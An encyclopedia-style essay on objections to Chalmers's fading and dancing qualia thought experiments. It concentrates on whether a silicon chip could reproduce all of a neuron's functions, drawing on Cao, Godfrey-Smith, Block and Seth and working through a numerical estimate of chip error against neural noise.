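# Objections to the fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments

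## The two replacement arguments

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments are thought experiments in the philosophy of mind. In both, surgeons replace parts of a conscious person's brain with silicon chips that do the same work, and the reader has to decide what happens to the person's experience during the replacement. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers used them to argue that experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. If he is right, a sufficiently exact silicon copy of a human brain would see red and feel pain just as the human does.

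Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. It is widely accepted that qualia depend lawfully on physical events, but philosophers disagree about which physical properties matter. Some have proposed biochemical properties and some quantum-mechanical ones, while many say they do not know. Chalmers proposes functional organisation, and both thought experiments depend on exactly what he means by it.

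### Functional organisation and the invariance principle

A functional organisation is a pattern of cause and effect, described without any mention of the material that carries it. Three ingredients specify one:

1. a number of components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how the outputs depend on the components' states.

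A simple example is a system with two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off. A goes on if the input was on a moment ago. B goes on if A was on a moment ago. The output copies B, so the system repeats its input two moments later. These rules are its entire functional organisation. Two electronic switches could realise it, and so could two people holding flags, provided that the first person's flag actually responds to the input and the second person's flag to the first. In general, a physical system realises a functional organisation when it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the causal relations among the parts match the specification.

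A system can be divided into parts in many ways, so it has many functional organisations. The grain of a description is how finely it divides the system. At a very coarse grain, a brain has two components, its left and right hemispheres, and a much simpler device could share that two-part pattern without being able to do anything a person does. Chalmers therefore requires a description fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably fine enough, and allows that a coarser one might be too.

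Other philosophers who sympathise with functional accounts also think it matters a lot how finely systems are compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that Andy Clark defends a "microfunctionalism" based on fine-grained units such as those of a neural network. Clark agrees with William Lycan that a system could match a person's organisation and still lack qualia if the two were compared in large units.

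Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share a functional organisation at this fine grain and are in corresponding states at the time. The second condition excludes cases like a sleeping twin, who might share a person's organisation in a loose sense but does not share the person's experiences at that moment. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original.

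The principle is a conditional about what a silicon isomorph of a human brain would experience if there were one. It doesn't imply that there could be one. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that someone could accept the principle and also hold that the laws of nature allow no isomorph of a human brain except another arrangement of neurons, glia and the like.

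### Absent and inverted qualia

People who reject the principle usually have one of two cases in mind. The first is absent qualia, in which a functional isomorph of a conscious being has no experience at all. Ned Block's example is the population of China, arranged so that together they realise the functional organisation of a brain. Block found it bizarre to suppose that this arrangement would give rise to a group mind. John Searle made a similar point with water pipes and wind machines.

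The second case is inverted qualia. Two functional isomorphs look at the same ripe tomato. One has a red experience, the kind people ordinarily have when they look at red things, and the other has a blue one. Both call the tomato red and can pick it out from a bowl of limes, and they can't discover the difference by talking to each other. Someone who accepts this case can grant that silicon systems are conscious, but denies that functional organisation determines which experiences a system has.

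Chalmers does not think that the Chinese population thought experiment settles much. It seems absurd that a crowd should have an experience, but it seems no less absurd that 10¹¹ neurons should, and they do. His intuitions conflict with those of his opponents, and an experiment is unlikely to decide between them. He offers the replacement arguments as a way to resolve the disagreement.

The fading qualia and dancing qualia arguments concern only nomological possibility. A state of affairs is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature permit it (Chalmers also says "empirically" or "naturally" possible), and logically possible if it contains no contradiction. A stone that hovers when someone lets go of it is logically possible but nomologically impossible. Chalmers grants that absent and inverted qualia are at least intelligible, and that their logical possibility, if established,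 would refute the strongest forms of functionalism. But he denies that the laws of this world allow either case. He draws a comparison with relativity, where people can conceive of a world in which Einstein's theory is false, but this is no evidence against the theory.

### The fading qualia argument

Philosophers imagined replacing neurons well before Chalmers's 1995 paper. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, described chips taking over a speaker's brain cells until the speaker, while talking as before, would "eventually stop meaning anything by it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Savitt discussed a similar scenario in 1982. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, imagined replacing the neurons of a man called Fred with tiny people, in about a trillion operations. Searle (1992) described a patient whose experience shrinks to nothing while the behaviour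 stays the same. Chalmers calls the scenario "relatively familiar" and considers his own contribution to be a correct analysis of it and a second argument that builds on it.

The fading qualia argument is a reductio, deriving something unacceptable from the opposite of its conclusion. Speaks's (2018) teaching handout, *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, reduces it to two premises: if absent qualia are empirically possible, so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not empirically possible. It follows that absent qualia are not empirically possible either. A longer version is more useful here because the objections target steps that the short one combines. The conscious person is called Dave here, following Mogensen.

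- F1. Assume that absent qualia are nomologically possible. Then Dave could have a silicon functional isomorph, Robot, that has no experience.
- F2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each differs from the one before by a very small replacement, and every one of them is a functional isomorph of Dave.
- F3. Somewhere along the series experience gives out, either all at once at a single small replacement (suddenly disappearing qualia) or by degrees (fading qualia).
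- F4. It does not give out all at once.
- F5. If it gives out by degrees, then some system in the middle of the series, Joe, is conscious and rational and yet wrong about practically everything he is experiencing.
- F6. The laws of nature do not allow a conscious, rational being to be that wrong about its own experience.
- F7. So the assumption in F1 is false, and absent qualia are nomologically impossible.

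Most of the argument's detail is in F2. Surgeons first replace one neuron with a chip that has the same local function. Tiny transducers on the chip convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal and sends out the result in electrical and chemical form, so the neighbouring neurons receive just what they would have received from the old cell. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate through an ordinary digital connection instead of chemicals. As the silicon region grows, biochemistry remains only at its edge and in the brain tissue outside it, until no neurons are left. If glial cells (the non-neuronal cells of the brain) turn out to play a role in the processing, the surgeons replace them too.

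The body stays connected throughout, so every system in the series has Dave's behavioural dispositions. Chalmers imagines each system at a basketball game. Dave has a throbbing headache, smells the junk food, and sees bright red and yellow uniforms. Robot sits in the same seat and makes the same remarks about the uniforms, but by assumption experiences nothing.

Under F3, the qualia must either disappear suddenly or fade in between. Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance because it would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. If the qualia fade instead, Joe perhaps experiences a tepid pink where Dave experiences bright red, but he still praises the vivid colours because he is Dave's functional isomorph. The argument depends most heavily on F6, where Chalmers relies on what he takes to be an obvious empirical fact about consciousness, that rational beings with the right concepts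 can form reasonable judgments about their experiences.

The same reasoning covers any isomorph, silicon or not, that a series of small replacements can reach. Chalmers imagines tiny homunculi replacing the neurons one at a time. The homunculi then take on more than one job each, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does all the work with a huge stack of paper. This is more or less Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organisation has survived, the system, though not the homunculus, has Dave's experiences. Some readers will regard that as a discovery, and others as a sign that one of the premises is false.

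### The dancing qualia argument

Even if the fading argument works, it does not rule out inverted qualia. Robot might be conscious and see blue where Dave sees red. Running the same argument again does not help, because the intermediate systems would have experiences somewhere between red and blue, and they would not be wrong about those experiences in the way Joe is about his. When they report a vivid colour, they would be experiencing one, and when they report a difference between two shades, their experiences could differ to match.

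Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, make the related point that organisational invariance is a stronger claim than the claim that experience and cognition correspond. Red experiences and blue ones can each correspond to the same set of judgments and abilities. The correspondence limits which experiences can accompany a given functional organisation, but does not determine a single one. To rule out inversion, then, Chalmers has to consider a change within a single subject.

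- D1. Assume that inverted qualia are nomologically possible. Then Dave could have a red experience while a silicon isomorph of his, in the corresponding state, has a blue one.
- D2. Cut the series between them into tenths. At least one pair of neighbouring systems, with no more than a tenth of the brain replaced between them, have experiences that differ noticeably.
- D3. Surgeons can install the silicon circuit in which the neighbours differ as a backup, next to its neural counterpart, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch leaves functional organisation as it was.
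- D4. Flipping the switch changes the subject's experience, say from red to blue.
- D5. The subject makes no new judgment when the switch flips, and so does not notice the change.
- D6. A rational subject who is paying attention would notice a change that large.
- D7. So the assumption in D1 is false, and inverted qualia are nomologically impossible.

The reasoning for D2 is arithmetic. The tenths give eleven systems with ten steps between them. Suppose that differences between experiences have sizes, and let *j* be the largest difference that a subject fails to notice. Ten steps of size *j* or less can cover at most 10*j*. Red and blue are further apart than that, so at least one step is larger than *j*, and a subject who went through it would be in a position to notice. This holds whether experience changes smoothly or abruptly along the series. The argument does not apply to two shades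 of red that lie within 10*j* of each other, so small inversions need separate treatment. The fraction need not be a tenth, but it has to be fairly small, because with half the brain on the switch, one might say that flipping it creates a new person.

Chalmers then simplifies the case by making one neighbour Dave, who has all his neurons, and the other Bill, who differs from Dave only in having silicon in one small region. We can suppose that Bill's experience is blue, though it need not be. The surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Dave's head. Both circuits can receive inputs the whole time, so their states stay up to date, but the switch determines which one acts on the rest of the brain.

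Before anyone flips the switch, the new circuit has no influence on anything in Dave's brain, so he still sees the apple on his desk as red. After the flip, Dave is physically the same as Bill except for an idle neural circuit, and Bill sees blue, so Dave now sees blue (D4). If someone flips the switch back and forth, Dave's experience "dances" between red and blue.

Yet the rest of the brain receives the same signals it would have received without the flip. Dave shows no surprise, and his attention does not wander. If judgments are functional states, he makes no new ones. Even if they are not, Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that swapping one circuit for another with the same function could add the thought that the colours have just changed. He also thinks that an attentive subject would notice such a change. This premise, D6, turns the strange case into an objection to inverted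 qualia.

The switch also works against absent qualia. If two neighbours in the series from Dave to an unconscious Robot had noticeably different experiences, installing the backup circuit and flipping the switch would make Dave's experience alternate between vivid and tepid without his noticing. In 1995 Chalmers considered this more convincing against absent qualia than the fading argument. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers regarded the fading argument as stronger.

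### What Chalmers claims for the arguments

Chalmers presents both as plausibility arguments. He does not think proof is available in this area, where nobody can even disprove that there is only one conscious being in the world. An opponent can still defend absent qualia, but must then accept either the case of Joe or a sudden disappearance of experience. An opponent can also defend inverted qualia, but must then accept that experiences can switch back and forth unnoticed. Chalmers compares the arguments with Schrödinger's cat, which refutes no interpretation of quantum mechanics but which defenders of every interpretation have to explain somehow.

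Chalmers also does not try to rule out the logical possibility of absent and inverted qualia, for two reasons. First, fading and dancing qualia both seem intelligible, however unlikely they are. Second, even if they were contradictory, that might establish that if one system with functional organisation *F* has a certain experience, then every system with *F* logically must have it. It would not establish that any system with *F* logically must have experiences at all. People know that brains give rise to experience because they have experiences, which is an empirical fact.

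Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. On this view, the laws of nature guarantee that a system with the right functional organisation has the corresponding experiences, but it does not follow that having the experiences is the same thing as having the organisation. Van Heuveln and colleagues list the rejection of materialism among the background assumptions of the dancing argument. Chalmers does reject materialism, but the argument does not require him to. None of D1 to D6 mentions materialism, and Chalmers describes the conclusion as compatible with some forms of physicalism as well as with property dualism, the view that experiential properties are additional to physical ones.

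### Where the objections strike

Doubts about whether a chip could ever do a neuron's job apply to F2, which supplies the series of replacements, and D3, which supplies the backup circuit. *Minds and Material Composition* describes another case that bears on F2, in which the neurons no longer affect one another and an outside controller makes each of them fire at the right moment. This preserves the firing pattern but not the causal relations between the neurons, so the case tests how much of F2 depends on the word "causal" in the definition of functional organisation.

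Mogensen disputes F3, the claim that experience must either disappear suddenly or fade. He argues that it can be indeterminate, for part of the series, whether the system has any experience, and that this is neither sudden disappearance nor fading.

The objection that the argument is a sorites, like the one that removes grains from a heap of sand, is the hardest to match to a premise. It fits a popular restatement better than the original. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the argument as an induction, in which replacing one neuron leaves consciousness the same and the surgeons repeat the step until the brain is gone. None of the premises F1 to F6 includes that claim about replacing one neuron. The closest is F4, which rules out only a drop from rich experience to none.

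Philosophers who think that Joe is possible deny F6. According to Mogensen, Block replies that Joe does have a pathology, because his introspective processes are misfiring, and that it begs the question to call Joe healthy merely because his functional organisation matches Dave's. Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Its proponents apply all of F1 to F7 to systems that match Dave only in their inputs and outputs, so the dispute is over whether F5 still holds for a system that need not share Dave's judgments.

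Mild inversions escape the dancing argument at D2, because ten unnoticeable steps can connect two similar shades. Van Heuveln and colleagues accept that it would be very implausible for one subject to miss dancing colours, but they dispute the step from D4 to D6. Flipping the switch replaces one physical system with another whose experience is different, and they argue that such a change does not by itself mean that any subject experiences a change.

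## One neuron replaced by a chip: whether it can be done

Both arguments need a chip that can replace a neuron without changing how the rest of the brain works. The fading argument uses billions of these chips (F2), and the dancing argument uses a circuit of them behind a switch (D3). If nothing made of silicon can do a neuron's job, no series of functional isomorphs leads from Dave to Robot, and the surgeons have no backup circuit to install.

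The objection is easiest to assess for a single neuron. Suppose surgeons want to replace one neuron in Dave's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, with a chip while he watches the basketball game.

### What the chip has to do

Chalmers requires the chip to have exactly the neuron's input/output function, and he does not mind how it achieves this. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers allows it either to look up each output in a stored table or to simulate the processes inside the cell. How hard the job is depends on how many kinds of input and output a neuron has, and there are a lot of them:

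- Neurons fire in brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses called spikes. The chip has to detect the currents that reached the old cell and fire when the cell would have fired. It may not even be right to treat the neuron as one component. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that the working unit may be a single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals. A dendrite can release chemicals locally with hardly any effect on the cell body.
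- At most junctions between neurons, a spike makes the cell release a chemical transmitter, which the next cell detects. The chip needs a supply of the right transmitters. Some of them also seep slowly through the fluid outside the cells, and some neurons share direct channels, called gap junctions, that let many types of molecule through. Ned Block listed both as things that might be hard to simulate in real time in a small space.
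- Some signals ignore the junctions altogether. Nitric oxide diffuses through cell membranes, so it can reach cells that have no connection with the one that released it. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), describes small molecules of this kind passing between neurons, glial cells and blood vessels, and affecting how easily the junctions between neurons change.
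- Neurons change with use. If an experimenter gives the same neuron the same stimulus repeatedly, it responds a little differently each time. The chip has to change in the same way, so its "output" has to include changes to its own future responses.
- A neuron is also a living cell that needs energy, and its energy supply affects its signals. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites a study by Chintaluri and Vogels which found that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, doubles as a signal between them.

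The protective spikes are easier to reproduce than some other items on this list. A chip has no oxygen damage to avoid, but it could keep a running estimate of the damage the old cell would have suffered and fire when the estimate got too high. The neighbouring neurons would receive the same spikes at the same times. Where metabolism affects only the timing of a cell's spikes, the chip can represent it with a few more internal variables.

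Nitric oxide is harder because neighbouring cells respond to the gas itself, which a chip cannot produce by calculation. Cao argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide at an infeasible number of places. Replacing the neighbours with chips too, and linking them digitally, would not solve the problem, because nitric oxide also reached cells that had no link to the original neuron. The chips would have to signal to all of those cells as well.

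Glial cells raise the same issue on a larger scale. Chalmers says the surgeons will replace them too if they matter, and there is now good evidence that they do. Cao cites work showing that astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. The surgeons therefore have to copy the brain's whole chemical environment as well as its wiring, though this does not refute F2.

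### Out of reach, against natural law, or uncomputable

Chalmers replies to three versions of the objection that the replacement is impossible: that engineers could never build the chip, that the laws of nature rule it out, and that no computer could calculate what a neuron does.

Chalmers says that a purely engineering problem would not matter much, because the argument is about what a system would experience if it existed. Someone might object that a neuron-sized space is too small for all the transducers and a store of chemicals. Chalmers replies that the store can be small, since the systems need to be isomorphic for only a few seconds, and that one can always imagine a bigger brain. He also doubts that a shortage of space could support a principled objection, because gradual replacement can presumably link some pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary to accept organisational invariance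 for those pairs and reject it for the rest.

A law of nature that prevented silicon from doing what neurons do would be a more serious obstacle, because the argument is about nomological possibility. Chalmers sees no principled reason to think silicon is limited in this way. He wrote in 1996 that prosthetic arms and legs already existed and prosthetic eyes were on the way, and asked why there couldn't be prosthetic neurons too. He also says that if silicon isomorphs do turn out to be impossible, the invariance principle still stands, because it doesn't imply that they are possible.

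The comparison with limbs is not very convincing. A prosthetic leg has a few jobs and meets the body at one place, while a neuron has many jobs and affects its surroundings along its whole length, using several chemicals. Cao similarly objects that when philosophers argue that different materials can perform the same function, they usually choose examples with one clear purpose, whereas the brain's parts have several purposes at once.

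She also describes a kind of impossibility between an engineering limit and a violation of natural law. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and a neuron contains a vast number of proteins. Simulating all of them might be possible in principle but require more time, space or energy than the laws of nature make available inside a skull. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* focuses on energy, arguing that unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information undermine the claim that minds do not depend on what they are made of.

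Chalmers could answer that speed doesn't matter. Elsewhere, when he replaces silicon chips with people, he first expands the system to many square miles and slows its inputs to a manageable rate. But this only works once all the neurons have gone. Joe still has half of his neurons, which work at their usual pace, so a chip that responds to them an hour late is no use. The switch in the dancing qualia argument also needs chips that work as fast as neurons. A bigger brain would not obviously help, because longer connections mean longer delays. So the intermediate systems, which the two arguments are about, are harder to build than the all-silicon one.

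Uncomputability is the boldest of the three claims. A function is computable if a digital computer with enough time and memory could work out its value for any input. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that a correct theory of quantum gravity may contain something uncomputable, and that the brain makes use of it. He argues from Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Penrose thinks that people can see that these sentences are true, and concludes that people are not formal systems. Chalmers replies that people can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent. They may have no way to find out whether a system complicated enough to simulate a human brain is consistent. He thinks that without the Gödel argument there is no reason to expect uncomputable laws in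 physics.

Seth has a different reason for doubting that computation is enough. Turing's theory of computation, on which digital computers rest, specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. Brains may depend on exact timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing chemicals. A digital computer can approximate all of these, but Seth points out that it generally can't reproduce them exactly.

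Even if he is right, the thought experiment does not need a digital chip. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that a functionalist can accept that some of the causal relations that matter to the mind are not computational. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation does not require digital processing. If a neuron's function turned out to be uncomputable, the surgeons could replace the digital chip with an analogue device whose voltages vary continuously.

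### Why an exact silicon copy may be impossible

Godfrey-Smith argues that the thought experiments require something that silicon parts cannot supply. He denies that silicon parts would do the same things as neurons, rather than claiming that they would do so and still lack some special ingredient. He presents his position as a form of functionalism that pays attention to finer detail.

Godfrey-Smith's case starts with how living cells work. The important processes happen at the scale of nanometres, in water, where molecules move constantly without anything driving them. Water molecules strike a large molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Computer engineers, by contrast, want parts that behave the same way every time and do not change with use. According to *Minds, machines, and molecules* (2020), sentience in Godfrey-Smith's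 account depends on the scale, context and randomness of living activity.

A brain and a computer might therefore match when described in terms of perceiving, learning and deciding, yet differ in many details of what they do. Chalmers tries to prevent this by choosing a grain fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions. Godfrey-Smith replies that behavioural dispositions can also be described at a finer or coarser grain. Two systems may both say "what a bright red" but differ in when they start the sentence and how much they vary from one occasion to the next.

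In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks there is no good answer to how closely a perfect duplicate's timing must match the original's. If the chip in Dave's visual cortex fires a millisecond late, something is different, and if an experience lasts a millisecond longer, that is a difference in experience too. Functional similarity comes only in degrees. As the surgeons replace more neurons, the small differences add up until the system works and behaves noticeably differently. The fading of Joe's experience is then no longer so strange, because other things about him have also changed.

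Some of the neglected details do seem to be connected with the mind. Godfrey-Smith describes experiments on fruit flies from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory. When a shape moved across a fly's visual field, the experimenters recorded electrical oscillations at 20 to 30 cycles a second, which grew or shrank with reward and weakened in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, they showed flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger one. When the experimenters used light to activate a reward circuit, so that the flies associated the small object with reward, they attended to it more, and their oscillations synchronized with its flicker.

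These results link the oscillations to attention, and linking attention to experience would take a further argument. They also do not show that a silicon chip would fail to reproduce the oscillations. A cycle at that rate lasts between 33 and 50 milliseconds, so a chip that fired a millisecond late would be out by 2 or 3 per cent of a cycle. But the chip would have to reproduce another output, the neuron's contribution to the electrical activity of the surrounding tissue, which depends partly on ions moving across membranes and not just on spikes.

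Cao reaches a similar conclusion from how evolution works. A process that already does one job gets recruited for another, and later processes come to depend on both. This makes it hard to change one part without disturbing many others, which she calls "generative entrenchment", a term from biology. Function therefore limits material far more than philosophers have assumed. One of her examples is a green brain. Probably no collection of green materials has all the properties that a brain needs. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate, even though one seems imaginable and colour has nothing to do with how a brain works.

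Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure programmable chips. Some of the winning configurations depended on where the components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to fix by running his chips in fridges set to different temperatures. A designer would have avoided both dependencies, but selection can produce circuits that rely on whatever physical effects are present. If a few runs of artificial selection produced circuits that were hard to transfer from one chip to another, it would be surprising if hundreds of millions of years of natural selection had produced neurons that were easy to transfer to chips.

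Cao herself says that one can accept all of this along with Chalmers's principle. Godfrey-Smith thinks he has removed an argument for the view that material does not matter, but he doesn't claim to have proved that biological details do matter. A computer might still reproduce everything important. So Cao and Godfrey-Smith make a good case that an exact silicon duplicate of a neuron is nomologically impossible, but leave open whether an inexact one would be good enough.

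### Block and Seth

Ned Block, who has defended a biological view for decades, listed the seeping transmitters and the gap junctions in an exchange with the philosopher Michael Tye, but then assumed that the replacement was possible. His main objection is that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on what carries out the brain's functions, then replacing the neurons may change the experience, even if Dave goes on saying the same things.

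Block discussed his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* with the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026. He distinguishes a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that carries out the pattern. An electronic calculator and a machine with gears can both add, but they do it with different realisers. He suggests that consciousness may need a particular kind of realiser, but he does not insist on a particular material. If silicon could support mechanisms similar to those of neurons, perhaps with different ions, that might be enough. Block says he finds this view about as plausible as the computational one, and that he has no strong evidence for it.

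According to Godfrey-Smith, one mechanism Block has suggested for experience is the continual alternation between electrical and chemical signals in the nervous system. Chalmers's surgeons start to remove this alternation as soon as they link two neighbouring chips digitally. If Block is right, the change that matters to experience could begin at the second replacement, even though each chip does everything Chalmers requires of it.

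SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on Block's paper, replies that a realiser fills a role of its own. The alternation between electrical and chemical signals is itself a pattern of causes and effects, and a finer description of functional organisation could include it. Block would then be disagreeing with Chalmers about how fine the description should be. Godfrey-Smith also suspects that Block's view is close to his own functionalism. But if Block means that the alternation matters *apart from* any difference it makes to how the brain works, he does have to address the case of Joe, whose chips work perfectly.

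Schwitzgebel separates these two positions in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* A biological naturalist, who thinks consciousness depends on biology, can say that computers will never match what brains do, or that they might match it and still not be conscious. Only the first claim is an objection to F2. Schwitzgebel thinks computers may well match what brains do, unless someone finds an in-principle argument that they can't.

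Seth tentatively makes that claim. He thinks it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is. One of his reasons is that brains use very little energy. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so that the same program gives the same result on any machine, but this requires constant error correction, which takes energy, so brains presumably do not work that way. If they compute at all, they probably do what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which is inseparable from the hardware that does it. Seth grants that a digital machine might simulate such a process, but says that nobody could guarantee an exact match. In a 2026 conversation hosted by Alex O'Connor, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, he applied this to metabolism, saying that some neurons interact with it, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include it.

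He also answers the reply that we can simply imagine the chip working. If there is good reason to think that the laws of nature forbid the chip, then imagining it tells us little about the world we live in. This is a fair point against Chalmers in particular, since he uses the same distinction between what we can imagine and what the laws of nature allow when his opponents say that they can imagine a functional isomorph with no experience.

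### What artificial neurons can do

Engineers have been building artificial neurons for more than thirty years. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical study of brain-like hardware, describes several of them:

| Device | What it reproduces |
| --- | --- |
| Mahowald and Douglas's silicon neuron (1991) | The spiking pattern of a neuron from the cortex in response to an injected current |
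| Keene and colleagues' hybrid synapse (2020) | Changes in the strength of a connection, driven by dopamine from living cells |
| Meng and colleagues' ionic device (2024) | The way dendrites process signals, using ions |
| SpiNNaker2, a large computer under construction | Up to 10 million simplified neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has |

The 1991 chip reproduces the pattern of a neuron's spikes, but the published comparison plots the chip's voltage on a scale of 1 volt and the living neuron's on a scale of 100 millivolts. To replace a real cell, the chip would need more circuitry to reduce its voltage, and it released no neurotransmitters. The 2020 device is closer to what Chalmers's surgeons need, because it responds directly to a chemical from living cells and changes with experience. But it is only one junction, and a neuron can have thousands. Even SpiNNaker2 would need 8,600 times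 as many units to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and its units are far simpler than neurons.

Each device copies one or two of a neuron's functions, and none takes a neuron's place in a working brain. The lack of such a replacement is only weak evidence about what the laws of nature permit. But devices that detect dopamine or work with ions suggest that chemistry itself is not the obstacle, and that the hard part is performing all the functions at once, in the same tiny space and at the right speed.

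*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* also helps explain what the two sides disagree about. A simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target. A duplicate must also share the target's relevant measurable properties and be governed by the same relevant causal processes. What counts as relevant depends on the scientific model. The 1991 chip may be close to a duplicate under a model that describes only currents and spikes, but not under one that includes nitric oxide. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom the study quotes, thinks that a perfect input/output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", well beyond the electronic substitutes Chalmers imagines.

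### Whether a close copy is good enough

Chalmers argues that even if no chip can match a neuron exactly, a close approximation is as good as an exact match for duplicating cognitive capacities. Random fluctuations in the brain swamp any detail beyond a certain level of precision, so nothing the brain reliably does can depend on that detail. If noise swamps everything finer than one part in 10¹⁰, a copy accurate to one part in 10²⁰ will do as well as the brain itself can reliably do. Small errors might still grow and lead the copy to do something that Dave did not do on this occasion, but Dave might have done the same if the noise had been slightly different. The engineers could even add artificial noise to the chip.

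He uses a thought experiment to show why unlimited precision would matter if brains had it. No computer can determine, for every program, whether the program will stop on every input. But a single quantity with infinitely many digits could store the answers. Its *n*th digit would be 1 if the *n*th program always stops and 0 if it does not. A device that could read the quantity with perfect accuracy could therefore solve a problem that no digital computer can. Noise would scramble all but the first few digits, so no brain can work this way.

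Godfrey-Smith has two answers. First, noise plays a role in how living systems function, so a difference in noise is another functional difference between the brain and the copy. Second, Chalmers considers only a single operation, but a neuron changes every time it responds, and those changes affect how it responds next. If a chip stays within the normal range each time but changes in a slightly different way, its behavior will gradually diverge from that of the neuron it replaced.

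A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Suppose, for simplicity, that each fires once a second and that chips have replaced all of them. If each chip makes one mistake in every million spikes, either firing when the neuron would not have or failing to fire when it would, the chips together make 86,000 mistakes a second.

Suppose that the original neurons were much less reliable than this. If Dave could live through the same second twice, with only the noise different, one spike in a hundred would differ, half extra and half missing. (The figure is invented, and the conclusion does not depend on its exact size.) That is 860 million differences a second, ten thousand times as many as the chips add. The number of neurons multiplies both counts, so the ratio is the same for a brain of any size, and a tiny error rate does not become important just because the brain is big.

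The effect of the errors depends on whether they lean in one direction. Random errors mostly cancel out. If there are *n* of them, each equally likely to add or remove a spike, the total number of spikes typically shifts by about the square root of *n*. If all *n* errors go the same way, the total shifts by *n*.

| Effect on the brain's total number of spikes | In one second | In one hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
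| Typical shift from natural noise | 29,000 | 1.8 million |
| Typical shift from chip errors in random directions | 300 | 18,000 |
| Shift if every chip error is a missing spike | 86,000 | 310 million |

Random errors in the chips make no detectable difference. But if every error is a missing spike, the total error is about three times the typical natural variation after one second and about 176 times after an hour. Chalmers's reply therefore works for random errors, however many neurons there are, but not for the sort of drift Godfrey-Smith has in mind, which comes from a bias. Even a bias ten thousand times smaller than the noise is a problem, because bias accumulates faster than noise.

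The calculation leaves out feedback. Living brains have mechanisms that keep neurons' activity within normal limits, and these might correct the bias if the chips took part in them. But learning could make the bias worse, since a missing spike may weaken a connection and cause more spikes to go missing.

Chalmers also has a good reply to the point about drift. The series in F2 is a set of different systems, and each has to match Dave only for the few seconds it takes to watch some basketball and say how bright the uniforms are, so small biases have little time to build up. Cao allows that plasticity may not matter much over a few hundred milliseconds, though she adds that some forms of adaptation are faster.

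Even a bias that stands out from the noise can be very small. In the table, the brain with the biased chips produces a millionth fewer spikes than Dave's. A statistician with perfect records could detect the difference, but it would be remarkable if it turned a throbbing headache into a mild twinge. Godfrey-Smith can reply that the actual differences between silicon and neurons would be much larger, and given the list of things a neuron does, he may well be right. But then the objection depends on how large the differences would be, and we can't infer that from the fact that an exact copy is impossible.

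### If there can be no silicon isomorph

If functional organisation includes everything that neurons do, down to the nitric oxide and the millisecond timing, and no silicon part can match it, then Chalmers's principle still holds, as he says it would. Silicon systems would not be counterexamples, because none of them would be a functional isomorph of a human brain. For the same reason, the principle would have no implications for whether any silicon system is conscious. The assumption in F1, that Dave could have a silicon isomorph with no experience, would still be false, but only because he could not have a silicon isomorph of any kind, so the fading argument would no longer be needed to refute it.

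The principle would also no longer apply to some proposed systems that are not made of silicon. Cao says that some of the strange systems philosophers have proposed as functional copies of a mind, such as an intelligent ant colony, could not have the right organisation, because the function restricts what the parts can be. The same would be true of the population of China and the homunculus with the stack of paper, since neither releases nitric oxide. The principle would still apply to Dave and a second Dave grown from living cells, but few of Chalmers's opponents doubted that those two would have the same experiences. It might also apply to a future artificial system with its own metabolism, which Godfrey-Smith does not rule out.

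Chalmers can avoid this by choosing a coarser grain. He might ignore millisecond timing and stray ions, and count two systems as isomorphs if they make the same discriminations, form the same judgments and say the same things by sufficiently similar internal steps. Silicon chips have a much better chance of meeting that standard. But he then has to show that organisation at this coarser grain determines what a system experiences. He can't establish this by definition, since someone who thinks experience depends on the finer details will say he has left out what matters.

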